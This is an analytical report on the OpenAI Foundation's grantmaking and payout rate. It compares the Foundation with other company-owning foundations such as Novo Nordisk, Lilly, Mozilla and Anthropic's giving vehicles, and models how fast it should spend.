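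OpenAI's nonprofit may have funded some of this work before the resilience programme. A grants directory, Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, lists the Center for AI Safety, the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University among past recipients. The listing does not confirm this, because the two universities do many kinds of research and a directory entry is much weaker evidence than a tax return.

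The company has also helped pay for outside safety research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropic partners backed a fund of over $10 million that started in late 2023. An even share of the resilience grants would be about three times the size of that fund.

Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies already spend heavily on model safety. The Foundation's money would therefore make the most difference where companies have the least reason to pay, such as tests by outsiders who might recommend delaying a product. The $32.5 million would make little difference if it mainly funded research that OpenAI's own teams would do anyway. A list of recipients and amounts would show which kind of work the Foundation has chosen to fund. It publishes a list of recipients for its much smaller community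 grants.

### Economic futures

In late May 2026 the Foundation pledged an initial $250 million to prepare for AI's effects on the economy. According to Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the money will go to grants, partnerships and "direct work". The Foundation will use open calls and partnerships with institutions, and it expected to announce the first projects later that year.

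Part of the money will pay for better measurement. Siddarth and Zaremba argue that studies of which tasks AI can automate miss much of its effect on workers, which depends on how employers combine tasks into jobs. Income statistics can also miss benefits that people receive as cheap digital services instead of higher wages. The programme will support labour-market statistics around the world and test how AI can help people in poorer countries.

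Another part will help people who lose work. Options include wage insurance, which tops up the income of someone who takes a lower-paid job, and easier access to unemployment insurance. Siddarth and Zaremba are cautious about retraining because the evidence for traditional schemes is mixed. They want to judge programmes by whether people end up with better work and more stability.

The third part is for a future in which wages make up a much smaller share of income. The Foundation will study taxes on exceptional profits, public wealth funds like those of Norway and Alaska, and ways to give people a lasting claim on economic growth.

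Some of this is close to OpenAI's own policy work. OpenAI's website presents research projects by the Progressive Policy Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Windfall Trust on subjects such as benefits that follow workers between jobs and how to tax an economy with more AI. The Foundation could add something useful by paying researchers to compare the company's proposal for a public wealth fund with other ideas, including taxes that would cost OpenAI's shareholders more. The Foundation is one of those shareholders, so the research it funded could lead to taxes that reduce its own endowment.

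### The People-First AI Fund

The community fund opened for applications in September 2025. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied, and 208 received a total of $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000 each. The grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend them on anything their charity needed, including rent and salaries.

Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first fund, of $50 million, was "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits". The nonprofit had no shares when it set up that fund. The Foundation kept the amount at $50 million for 2026, when it owned well over $100 billion of stock, which makes Howard's complaint stronger.

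The OpenAI Foundation chose the recipients of the first fund's remaining $9.5 million without an open call. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution had reported that these grants would follow recommendations from the board. In June 2026 the Foundation named five health organisations and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which will help train local reporters to use AI. They received an average of about $1.6 million each, eight times as much as the earlier winners. One of them, Dollar For, helps low-income patients apply to have hospital bills forgiven and has cleared more than $150 million of debt. Another, Every Cure, uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against 18,500 diseases to find new uses for them.

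Any organisation that meets the rules can apply to the main fund. For 2026, OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) limited eligibility to US public charities with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million, with priority for those between $1 million and $8 million. Departments of larger institutions couldn't apply. The fund exempted some organisations that pass money on to smaller groups from the budget limit, but it restricts how those organisations can use their grants.

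In October, 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., received the $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. The average grant is nearly a third of a year's spending for a charity with a $1 million budget, and about 4% for one with an $8 million budget. The OpenAI Foundation chose arts groups, local news outlets, and organisations that help people get services. JustFix in New York is exploring AI tools to help renters understand their rent records and respond to eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable.

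### Civil society and philanthropy

Anna Makanju's programme helps charities and public services use AI. It began in August 2026 with a $100 million commitment to the Common Health Coalition, a US network of health organisations. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju says the first goal is to double hepatitis C cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

Hepatitis C has had a highly effective cure for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease still haven't had treatment. Patients often drop out of care between a test and a prescription. AI tools could search medical records for these patients and help staff decide whom to contact first. The coalition may later use the same system for HIV prevention and some curable cancers.

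This is the easiest of the Foundation's large grants to evaluate, because health departments can count cures. It will be harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from AI. If $100 million also pays for more nurses and outreach workers, cure rates might rise even if the software contributes very little. Comparing clinics that get both the software and the extra staff with clinics that get only the staff would separate the two effects.

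The programme's next big project was Cities Deliver, a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation announced in October. Nonprofits that work with city governments anywhere in the world could apply for grants of $500,000 to $2 million. If all the money goes to grants, it will fund 25 to 100 projects. Applications closed on November 29, so the money was still a pledge in early December.

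### Open calls and invitations

The Foundation has awarded 371 grants totaling $90.5 million through its two completed open calls. The Common Health Coalition alone is due to receive more than that. Open calls account for about 16% of the awards in the table, and the Foundation appears to have approached most of the other recipients itself.

The two methods suit different work. Only a few laboratories can grow brain tissue and train AI models on the results, and a good programme officer probably knows most of them. Nobody at the Foundation could know every legal aid office or small newsroom in the country, so an open call is the only fair way to find them. Unrestricted money also makes more sense for a legal aid office, because its managers understand local needs better than a funder does, whereas a grant to test a particular drug has to pay for that test.

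Open calls take up applicants' time. If each of the roughly 2,800 unsuccessful organisations in 2025 spent 20 hours applying, they spent 56,000 hours in total, or about 28 years of full-time work. A short first-round form would reduce this.

Invitations are quicker, but they favour organisations the staff already know. Publishing criteria, as Mahajan and Trefethen did for health data, gives outsiders a better chance to propose projects. For an award as large as $100 million, the Foundation should also explain why it chose one recipient over others. Makanju makes a good case for working on hepatitis C, but she doesn't compare the coalition with other groups that could have run the project.

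### Is the charity paying the company's costs?

RAISE US is the clearest case where the Foundation may have paid for something the company would otherwise have funded. Former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched it in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) describes it as a $500 million effort, a total that covers all its backers.

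The organisation is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. According to Quartz (2026), it is supporting an AI-powered career guidance platform in Arkansas. In Maryland it will help expand a service-year programme that leads participants into fields with worker shortages, and set up support for displaced workers who want to start businesses. It is also considering wage insurance.

Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's competitors seem to have paid from their businesses, which changes who bears the cost. If the company gave $10 million, the Foundation would lose about $2.2 million through its stake and the other shareholders about $7.8 million. If the Foundation gives the money instead, the other shareholders pay nothing. So when a Foundation grant replaces a company donation, more than three-quarters of the money is in effect a gift to OpenAI's other investors.

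Press coverage also gave the company some of the credit. Axios put "OpenAI" in its headline, and Fortune (2026) listed the Foundation among the "companies" serving as anchor partners. A company that wants to be seen helping workers would normally pay for such publicity. RAISE US is also exploring changes to corporate taxes, which any large company has an interest in.

The grant can reasonably be defended. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says that major philanthropies joined alongside the employers, so charitable money isn't out of place. A month earlier, Siddarth and Zaremba had also said they wanted to support wage insurance, among other ideas. The behaviour of OpenAI's competitors suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI might have contributed if the Foundation hadn't.

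Other cases are more reassuring, because the company has kept paying for similar work. In late 2025 it offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, when it faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide. Three months after the Foundation announced its grant to Lenfest, the company committed a further $10 million to the institute's AI programme for newsrooms. At Lenfest, the Foundation's money doesn't seem to have replaced the company's. The Foundation could guard against such replacement elsewhere by asking the company, before each grant of this kind, whether it had planned to contribute.

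A related worry is that the grants might promote OpenAI's products. The Foundation says the People-First AI Fund is "product-agnostic", and under the fund's 2026 rules, an applicant's choice of AI tools won't affect funding decisions. This is believable because most recipients get unrestricted cash, which they can spend on a competitor's software or on no software at all. By contrast, up to half of the company's Lenfest package consists of software credits, according to *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program* (Blake, 2026).

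But the fund still favors AI, because applicants must show a genuine interest in exploring it. A legal aid office that wants another lawyer has a weaker application than one that wants to try a chatbot. OpenAI is one of the largest sellers of AI tools and will probably win some of the resulting business, even if the Foundation never mentions ChatGPT. The promise also covers only the community fund, and it doesn't address the complaint about RAISE US, which is about whose money the Foundation is saving.

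## How do other foundations that own companies pay out?

Large foundations tied to a company give away about 1% to 5% of their assets a year, and those near the top of that range must meet a legal minimum. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which has no set payout percentage, awarded about 1% in 2024. The Lilly Endowment in Indianapolis has to distribute about 5% because it is a US private foundation.

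| Body | Tie to the company | Payout rule | Assets | Yearly giving | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares, 77% of its votes | No set percentage | DKK 1,060 billion (2024) | DKK 10.1 billion awarded | 1% |
| Lilly Endowment | About a tenth of Eli Lilly, no control | 5% | About $80 billion (2024) | About $4 billion required | 5% |
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Sold Hughes Aircraft in 1985 | 3.5% | Roughly $25 billion | About $0.9 billion required | 3.5% |
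| Mozilla Foundation | Owns all of its businesses | No set percentage | $124 million, excluding the businesses' own funds (2023) | $26 million in programme spending | 21% |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic owns the fund | None | $74 billion (November 2026) | None announced | 0% |

For Lilly and Howard Hughes, the table gives the legal minimum on those assets, and either may spend more.

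### Anthropic: control without an endowment

The OpenAI Foundation holds both the votes that control OpenAI and the shares that fund its grants. Anthropic separates the two. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors but has no shares it could sell, while a company fund, the employees and the founders hold the stock meant for charity.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, for people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Anthropic says the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan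 joined.

That majority depends on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written shortly before Anthropic's IPO, reports that the trust had filled three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. Each side therefore had three directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a more complicated share structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board through its Class T stock. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither class has any claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders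 have left. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Anthropic's trustees therefore have less secure power than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, but also less reason to avoid using it. If the trustees replaced a director who wanted to rush out a dangerous model, and the share price fell, they would lose nothing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's own shares would lose value in a similar case.

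### Anthropic's promised giving

Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 with 5% of its shares. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued them at about $74 billion on November 23. They are Class N shares and, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, have no vote.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, including direct payments to groups such as workers who lose out to AI. The rules for charities therefore don't apply. The fund has no minimum payout and no charity board that an attorney general could hold to account. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving and has promised more detail on its governance.

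Anthropic's board may add 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the IPO price of $83 a share. If the price reached $124.50 and the board agreed, the fund would hold 7% of the company. That stake would be worth about $148 billion, twice the fund's value in November. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant pays off only after a tenfold rise, but it is a contractual right, whereas Anthropic's directors can choose to add nothing.

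Employees have also pledged stock, which Anthropic matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half of the staff take part. The founders have separately promised 80% of their holdings. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts those holdings at roughly 1.69 billion shares before any giving.

| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | How binding | When shares can move |
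|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares already in the fund | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and company match | About $70 billion | Shares already pledged | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' 80% pledge | About $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Up to a year after the IPO |

These promises total about $262 billion, more than the OpenAI Foundation's endowment. But nearly half of that comes from the founders' pledge, which they can withdraw at any time. The pledge also lets them give to donor-advised funds, which have no payout requirement, so they could fulfill it years before any working charity receives money.

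The founders would lose little influence by giving shares away. Sataua notes that each founder keeps a say over the Class F share as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary voting stock they had at the IPO. The wish to keep control therefore doesn't justify slow giving, and the same is true at the OpenAI Foundation.

Anthropic's charitable spending is still small. It has committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Canelakes reports that the first payments from the Bay Area fund totaled $500,000. None of these commitments appears to draw on the Public Benefit Fund.

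Some forecasts are much larger. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Employees' actual donations in 2027, after the first restrictions on selling shares end, will be a better guide than what people intend to give.

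### Mozilla: living on royalties

The Mozilla Foundation owns the maker of Firefox outright. It also owns newer businesses such as Mozilla.ai, which it started in 2023 and which develops open-source AI tools. Mozilla wants these businesses to build products that fit its vision of the internet and to send money back to the foundation.

Most of that money arrives as royalties. In 2023 the businesses paid the Mozilla Foundation $18.6 million, and it received another $7.8 million in donations and outside grants. According to Mozilla, the foundation spent almost all of this, $26 million, on its programmes: $17.2 million to support fellows and award winners, $6.2 million on campaigns and events, and $2.6 million on research.

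That was 21% of the Mozilla Foundation's own assets, by far the highest rate in the table. But the businesses hold most of the group's money, and the rate falls below 3% if their cash and investments of more than $1 billion are included.

Counting only grants to other organisations gives another very different figure. Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax return, lists 18 grants in 2024 worth $712,000, or 0.6% of its assets. Grants had fallen 81% in one year. Grants alone understate the foundation's spending because it does much of its work through its own staff and fellows. In November 2024, however, it cut about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division.

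A royalty is useful to a charity whose shares are hard to sell, because the business owes it on revenue and so pays it even when there are no profits. Mozilla's royalties in 2023 were about 2.8% of the group's revenue of $653 million. The same percentage of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion would be $1.4 billion a year, more than the OpenAI Foundation has promised for its first year of large-scale giving.

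Royalties would be harder for OpenAI to arrange than for Mozilla, which has no outside shareholders to object, because OpenAI's other shareholders would bear more than three-quarters of the cost. Royalties also make a charity's income depend on how one business performs, and most of Mozilla's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

### Novo Nordisk: control paid for by dividends

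The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the closest match to the OpenAI Foundation in size and power. Through an investment company, Novo Holdings, it owns about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, because its Class A shares carry ten times as many votes as the shares the public can buy. Its statutes forbid it to sell the Class A shares.

At the end of 2024, Novo Holdings, which manages the Novo Nordisk Foundation's endowment, had about DKK 1,060 billion (roughly $148 billion) under management, about three-quarters of it in Novo Nordisk stock. The foundation awarded DKK 10.1 billion (about $1.4 billion) in grants that year. The OpenAI Foundation has recently been approving about $1.5 billion a year from a slightly larger endowment. By this comparison, the OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2026 is ordinary for a foundation that controls a company and has no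 minimum payout.

Novo Nordisk paid about DKK 50 billion in dividends for 2024. Novo Holdings' 28% share was about DKK 14 billion, enough to cover all the foundation's grants and leave some to invest. Novo Holdings has also raised cash by selling shares back to the company during buybacks, while keeping its stake near 28%. OpenAI is losing money, so it can't easily fund its foundation through dividends or buybacks.

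Danish law sets no payout percentage for such foundations, but it requires them to explain their distribution policy each year. This doesn't force a board to give more, as the 1% rate shows, but outsiders can compare the stated policy with what the foundation gives.

A low payout rate can also rise because the foundation's assets lose value, even if it pays out no more money. Novo Nordisk's share price roughly halved in 2025 as competitors took sales from its weight-loss drugs. If the rest of the portfolio had kept its value, the same DKK 10.1 billion would have been about 1.5% of the remaining assets.

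The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes that autumn to change the company's board. It wanted a faster overhaul than the directors would accept, and in October 2025 the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders then elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board as well. A foundation with a minority of the shares can evidently replace most of a board if staff and other investors don't unite behind a rival. OpenAI's nonprofit directors failed to keep Altman out in 2023, when staff and investors rallied round him.

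The Novo Nordisk Foundation also has a majority stake in an AI business, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation. When the centre started in 2024, the foundation owned 85% and Denmark's state export and investment fund owned the other 15%. The centre runs Gefion, a supercomputer with 1,528 Nvidia H100 chips, and sells computing time to researchers and companies. It doesn't develop frontier models. The foundation contributed around DKK 600 million, under 0.1% of its assets. The centre is better understood as a way to support Danish science than as a source of money for grants.

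### The Lilly Endowment: one stock and a 5% rule

Members of the Lilly family created the Lilly Endowment in 1937 with stock in their drug company, Eli Lilly, and most of its wealth is still in that stock. It funds religion, education and community development, much of it in Indiana. Its assets grew from about $62 billion at the end of 2023 to about $80 billion a year later, as the company's weight-loss drugs pushed up the share price.

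Five percent of the endowment's $80 billion is $4 billion. Eli Lilly's 2024 dividends of $5.20 a share gave the endowment only about $500 million, so it has to sell shares regularly. It has done so for years without crashing the share price or running out of stock. Its assets grew by about $18 billion in 2024, even after it paid that year's grants.

This weakens the argument that a foundation with one valuable stock can't afford to pay out 5%. But the Lilly Endowment has two advantages over the OpenAI Foundation. It can sell its shares on a stock exchange any trading day, and it has no control of the company to lose by selling. It owns about a tenth of Eli Lilly, well below the 20% limit on a private foundation's business holdings. US law imposes the payout rule and the ownership limit together, so the Lilly Endowment isn't evidence of how a foundation behaves when it has to pay out 5% and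 also controls the company.

Its experience also shows that a rising share price can lower the effective payout rate, because the payment can come a year after the valuation. If a foundation's assets average $40 billion in one year, it owes $2 billion. If its assets have reached $80 billion by the time it pays, that $2 billion is only 2.5% of what it owns. A foundation that owned shares in a company growing as fast as OpenAI would therefore often have to pay out well below 5% of its current assets under a 5% rule.

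### Howard Hughes: after the sale

The aviator and businessman Howard Hughes founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in 1953, gave it Hughes Aircraft, a large defence contractor, and made himself the sole trustee. For most of the rest of his life, the institute spent at most a few million dollars a year on medical research, while the company's value was growing into the billions. Critics in Congress regarded the institute as a tax shelter.

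Hughes died in 1976 without settling who would succeed him as trustee. In 1984 a Delaware court appointed eight new trustees, and the next year they sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for about $5 billion. The IRS had long disputed the institute's claim to be a medical research organisation, a status that would exempt it from the private foundation rules. Under a 1987 settlement, the institute paid $35 million and agreed to spend an extra $500 million over ten years.

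The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is now one of the largest private funders of biomedical research in the United States, with a diversified endowment and a duty to spend at least 3.5% of it each year. Selling Hughes Aircraft to General Motors clearly helped, because it gave the trustees cash they could spend. But the new trustees came first, and they chose to sell. The change of board, the sale and a settlement with the IRS all happened within three years, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

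The episode is the nearest US precedent for officials making a company-owning charity spend more. Delaware's attorney general took part in the court case over the trustees, and the IRS could use a dispute over tax status as leverage. Neither relied on a general duty to spend at a reasonable pace. The institute could give up Hughes Aircraft without harming its purpose, because making radar and missiles had nothing to do with medical research. The OpenAI Foundation regards control of OpenAI as part of its mission, so a full sale isn't a realistic remedy in its case.

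### What research on industrial foundations has found

Most of the evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has led much of the research. Researchers first wanted to know whether a company can do well when it is owned by a foundation, which has no owners of its own and so nobody who profits personally from monitoring the managers.

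*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies and found that the foundation-owned ones performed no worse. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

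These studies compare companies whose founders put them into foundations with companies whose founders did not. Founders are more likely to put a business into a foundation when it is already stable and profitable, so foundation ownership may not have caused the good results. The findings still make it hard to argue that foundation control generally ruins a company.

Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) is more relevant to OpenAI, because it compares foundation-owned companies with each other. They measured how separate each Danish foundation's board was from its company's management, partly by counting the people who sat on both boards. Companies performed better when the separation was greater. They argue that a separate board judges the company by its results, much as an outside investor would, while a board full of company insiders gets drawn into running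 it.

The OpenAI Foundation's board is nearly identical to the company's, which puts it at the close end of that scale. The Danish results are evidence against OpenAI's defence of the overlap, but they are only a correlation, and well-run companies may be more willing to let a separate board oversee them. The study also measured profits, so it can't show whether a more distant board would have given more to charity or stopped a dangerous product.

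There is less research on giving. Danish industrial foundations usually have charters that put the company's survival ahead of donations. A few of the largest make most of the grants. The foundations typically leave much of the profit in the business and give away part of the dividends, so their giving is steady but at a low rate, as at Novo Nordisk.

### Which features go with higher payout?

A legal minimum is the factor most clearly linked to higher payout. Lilly and Howard Hughes are both legally required to spend several times the percentage that Novo Nordisk's foundation awards. Five cases can't prove much by themselves, but foundations have an obvious reason to meet a legal minimum, since missing it brings a penalty or puts their tax status at risk.

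Regular access to cash also affects how much a foundation pays out. Lilly has a public market for its shares, Novo Nordisk's foundation receives dividends, and Mozilla receives royalties. But cash alone doesn't produce a high payout rate. Novo Nordisk's dividends would have paid for more grants than its foundation made in 2024, and the foundation's board chose to invest the difference.

Foundations that control companies seem to pay out less, partly because US law bars private foundations, which are subject to a 5% payout requirement, from controlling companies. A controlling foundation also has other uses for its money, such as buying new shares to avoid dilution. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation could both keep control with far fewer ordinary shares than they own, so control explains less of their caution about paying out than it first appears to.

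The comparison with OpenAI is weakest on how the shares are valued. Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly earn large profits from drugs they already sell, and thousands of investors set their share prices every day. OpenAI's shares have no such market, and their value depends on profits it may or may not earn years from now. A board could reasonably consider 1% of Novo Nordisk's market value a more reliable sum than 1% of OpenAI's valuation. Even with a public market, Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 at the close of their first day of trading to $87.64 at the close two trading days later, which cut the value of its Public Benefit Fund by about $8 billion.

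None of the older foundations has had to regulate its own company's products, either. Governments test insulin and aircraft before anyone can sell them. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can therefore concentrate on whether the business is well run, and the Lilly Endowment can leave even that to others. The Danish evidence that foundations are patient, competent owners comes from companies whose owners seldom had to choose between public safety and the value of their endowment.

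## How fast should such a foundation spend?

The Foundation should probably raise its annual giving from about 0.6% of its assets to about 5% within two or three years. That would be roughly $8 billion to $10 billion a year, less than the tens of billions some critics want. It should also sell shares faster than it makes grants, because the risk of a crash is a better reason to diversify than to rush grants.

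### The case for tens of billions a year

The day after the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over the next year, Davidmanheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, called the sum far too little. He was writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. He considers three possible futures and thinks the Foundation should spend quickly in all of them:

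- OpenAI keeps growing, so the stake rises by much more than 5% a year. Unless the Foundation spends a large part of the increase, it will only accumulate wealth.
- OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world. The stake becomes enormous just as a much richer world has less need of grants, so the Foundation should plan to spend everything within a decade.
- OpenAI falters and its valuation collapses. The Foundation should have sold while the price was high.

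The argument about transformative AI is the hardest for OpenAI to dismiss, because it relies on what the company's own leaders expect. Not For Private Gain cites a recent interview in which Altman said he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. A board that believed him would have little reason to save 99% of its money for later. But Altman is one of 11 directors, and Tobias Häberli, replying to Davidmanheim, doubted that the others all share his view.

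Most of the post's arithmetic is roughly right. Davidmanheim's $150 billion valuation of the stake is cautious, since Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* (2026) had put it at about $180 billion a week earlier. Five percent of $150 billion is $7.5 billion, which matches his "over $7 billion". But spending $150 billion over ten years takes only $15 billion a year, so "tens of billions" is right only if the stake keeps growing.

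In Davidmanheim's scenario, the stake grows a hundredfold in six years, to $15 trillion. Giving away $20 billion a year would then use about 25% of the eventual endowment, not about 13% as Davidmanheim says. The 13% is one year's grants divided by the starting $150 billion. Six such grants, each made at the start of a year, would total $120 billion, and at that growth rate the shares sold to pay for them would have been worth $3.7 trillion by the end.

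His conclusion still holds after the correction, because the Foundation would still have more than $11 trillion and would struggle to spend it well. His growth assumption is weaker, because it implies that OpenAI would be worth about $58 trillion if the Foundation still held 26%. That is nearly twice the annual output of the United States.

### What the risk of a crash implies

A collapse looked less remote by December 2026. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Its revenue had levelled off after growing 50% between the second and third quarters. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash during the year. It was struggling to complete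 a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it sought.

OpenAI wasn't close to running out of money. A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate if most of it was cash. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their IPO price, so investors had not given up on AI developers in general.

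These figures are a good reason to sell shares but a weaker reason to make grants faster, because a foundation can sell $20 billion of stock, invest the money elsewhere and decide later how to give it away. Those investments should be outside AI, since OpenAI's troubles could also hurt its suppliers. When the revenue report came out, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% in a day. The new investments should also pay little interest or dividends, to protect the Foundation's status as a public charity.

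Selling $20 billion a year would be difficult while OpenAI is private. The company was struggling to complete a funding round of the same size, and the Foundation would be approaching many of the same investors. Private shares have few buyers at any one time, so a large sale can push down the price of even a sound company. Davidmanheim is therefore too quick to argue that if the Foundation's sales could make the price collapse, the valuation was a bubble anyway. But these difficulties come mostly from the size of the sales, and the Foundation could sell a few billion dollars of stock without running into them.

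### The case for waiting

Michael Townsend argued against spending quickly in a reply to Davidmanheim. He wrote that many grantees would choose $10,000 in six years over $100 now. He also argued that if OpenAI builds AGI, its nonprofit may be holding "humanity's endowment", and selling shares early would waste most of it.

Townsend's example requires the shares to more than double every year. At 20% a year, which is still very fast, $100 would become $299 in six years. Many charities would wait for that smaller gain, but a patient with Alzheimer's or a research group about to lose its staff might not.

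The more general argument for waiting is called patient philanthropy. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares investment returns with the growth of poor people's incomes. Global shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the last 125 years, while the income threshold for the world's poorest tenth has risen by 2.62% a year over the last 35. If an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income, a gift invested for ten years does about 28% more good than the same gift made today.

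A small yearly risk of losing the money, or of its managers abandoning their original aims, can erase this advantage. In the discussion below the post, the author suggests subtracting that risk from the expected return. If the risk is 1% a year, the benefit of waiting ten years falls to about 17%. At 3% a year, giving now is better. The risk could easily be higher than 3% for a foundation with nearly all its money in one unlisted company.

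If a foundation waits, other funders may also pay for the early work. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) models funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, only the impatient funders spend at first, and only the patient ones spend later. Patience is most valuable to a funder who has a small share of the total money. The OpenAI Foundation is in that position in medical research, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone spends more than $40 billion a year. In AI safety, the Foundation could easily become the largest charitable funder, and much of the early work might not happen if it waited.

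A funder can also learn what works before spending a lot. In 2015, for example, the charity evaluator GiveWell recommended three charities that it thought were 5 to 10 times as effective as giving cash to poor people, and by 2018 it had seven that it rated at 5 to 15 times, according to *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*. But GiveWell learned partly by recommending grants and studying the results, so a foundation that only holds its shares for three years learns much less.

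The biggest weakness in the case for waiting is that money may do less good in the futures where the shares are worth most. The Foundation will be richest if OpenAI succeeds spectacularly, but by then AI may already have made medical research cheap. If OpenAI fails, there may be plenty of good uses for money but little left to spend. Calculations that use an average growth rate leave out this connection, so they overstate the benefit of holding the shares. Model safety and help for displaced workers may be exceptions, because OpenAI's success could make both more urgent.

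### Ten years of giving

Suppose a foundation with assets A pays out a share p at the start of each year, and the rest grows at an annual rate g. After t years it has A(1+g)^t(1−p)^t. At a 15% payout, its total assets increase only if g is above about 17.6%.

The table starts with the $167 billion that the Foundation reported for the end of 2025. A 0.6% payout is $1 billion in the first year. In the growth case, the shares rise 20% every year. In the crash case, they stay flat until after the third year's grants, then lose 80% of their value and never recover. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

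| Payout | Growth: granted | Growth: left | Flat: granted | Flat: left | Crash: granted | Crash: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 25 | 974 | 10 | 157 | 4 | 31 |
| 5% | 161 | 619 | 67 | 100 | 32 | 20 |
| 15% | 274 | 204 | 134 | 33 | 78 | 7 |

At a 0.6% payout rate, the foundation gives away very little in any of these scenarios. In the crash, it loses about $131 billion that it neither granted nor moved into safer investments. At 5%, it gives away more than six times as much and, if growth continues, still ends the decade with nearly four times its original wealth.

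Early giving is expensive when the foundation's shares are growing in value. Paying out 5% instead of 0.6% adds $136 billion in grants over the decade but leaves the foundation with $355 billion less at the end. Each extra dollar granted reduces final wealth by about $2.60, so 5% is better only if a dollar granted during the decade does more good than $2.60 would afterwards. If the shares stay flat, each extra dollar granted reduces final wealth by one dollar.

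The growth case also supports Davidmanheim's warning about money becoming harder to spend. After a decade of paying out 0.6% a year, the foundation would have to give away $49 billion a year to reach 5%, which is more than the NIH spends now. It would have little experience of giving on that scale, because its largest annual budget until then would have been about $5 billion.

### Which assumption decides the answer

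The table covers only dollars, so it doesn't show which payout would do the most good. Estimating that requires further assumptions about how quickly money becomes less useful over time and how sharply returns diminish when a foundation gives more in a single year. Money could become less useful if, for example, AI solves a problem before grantees do or causes a disaster that earlier grants could have prevented.

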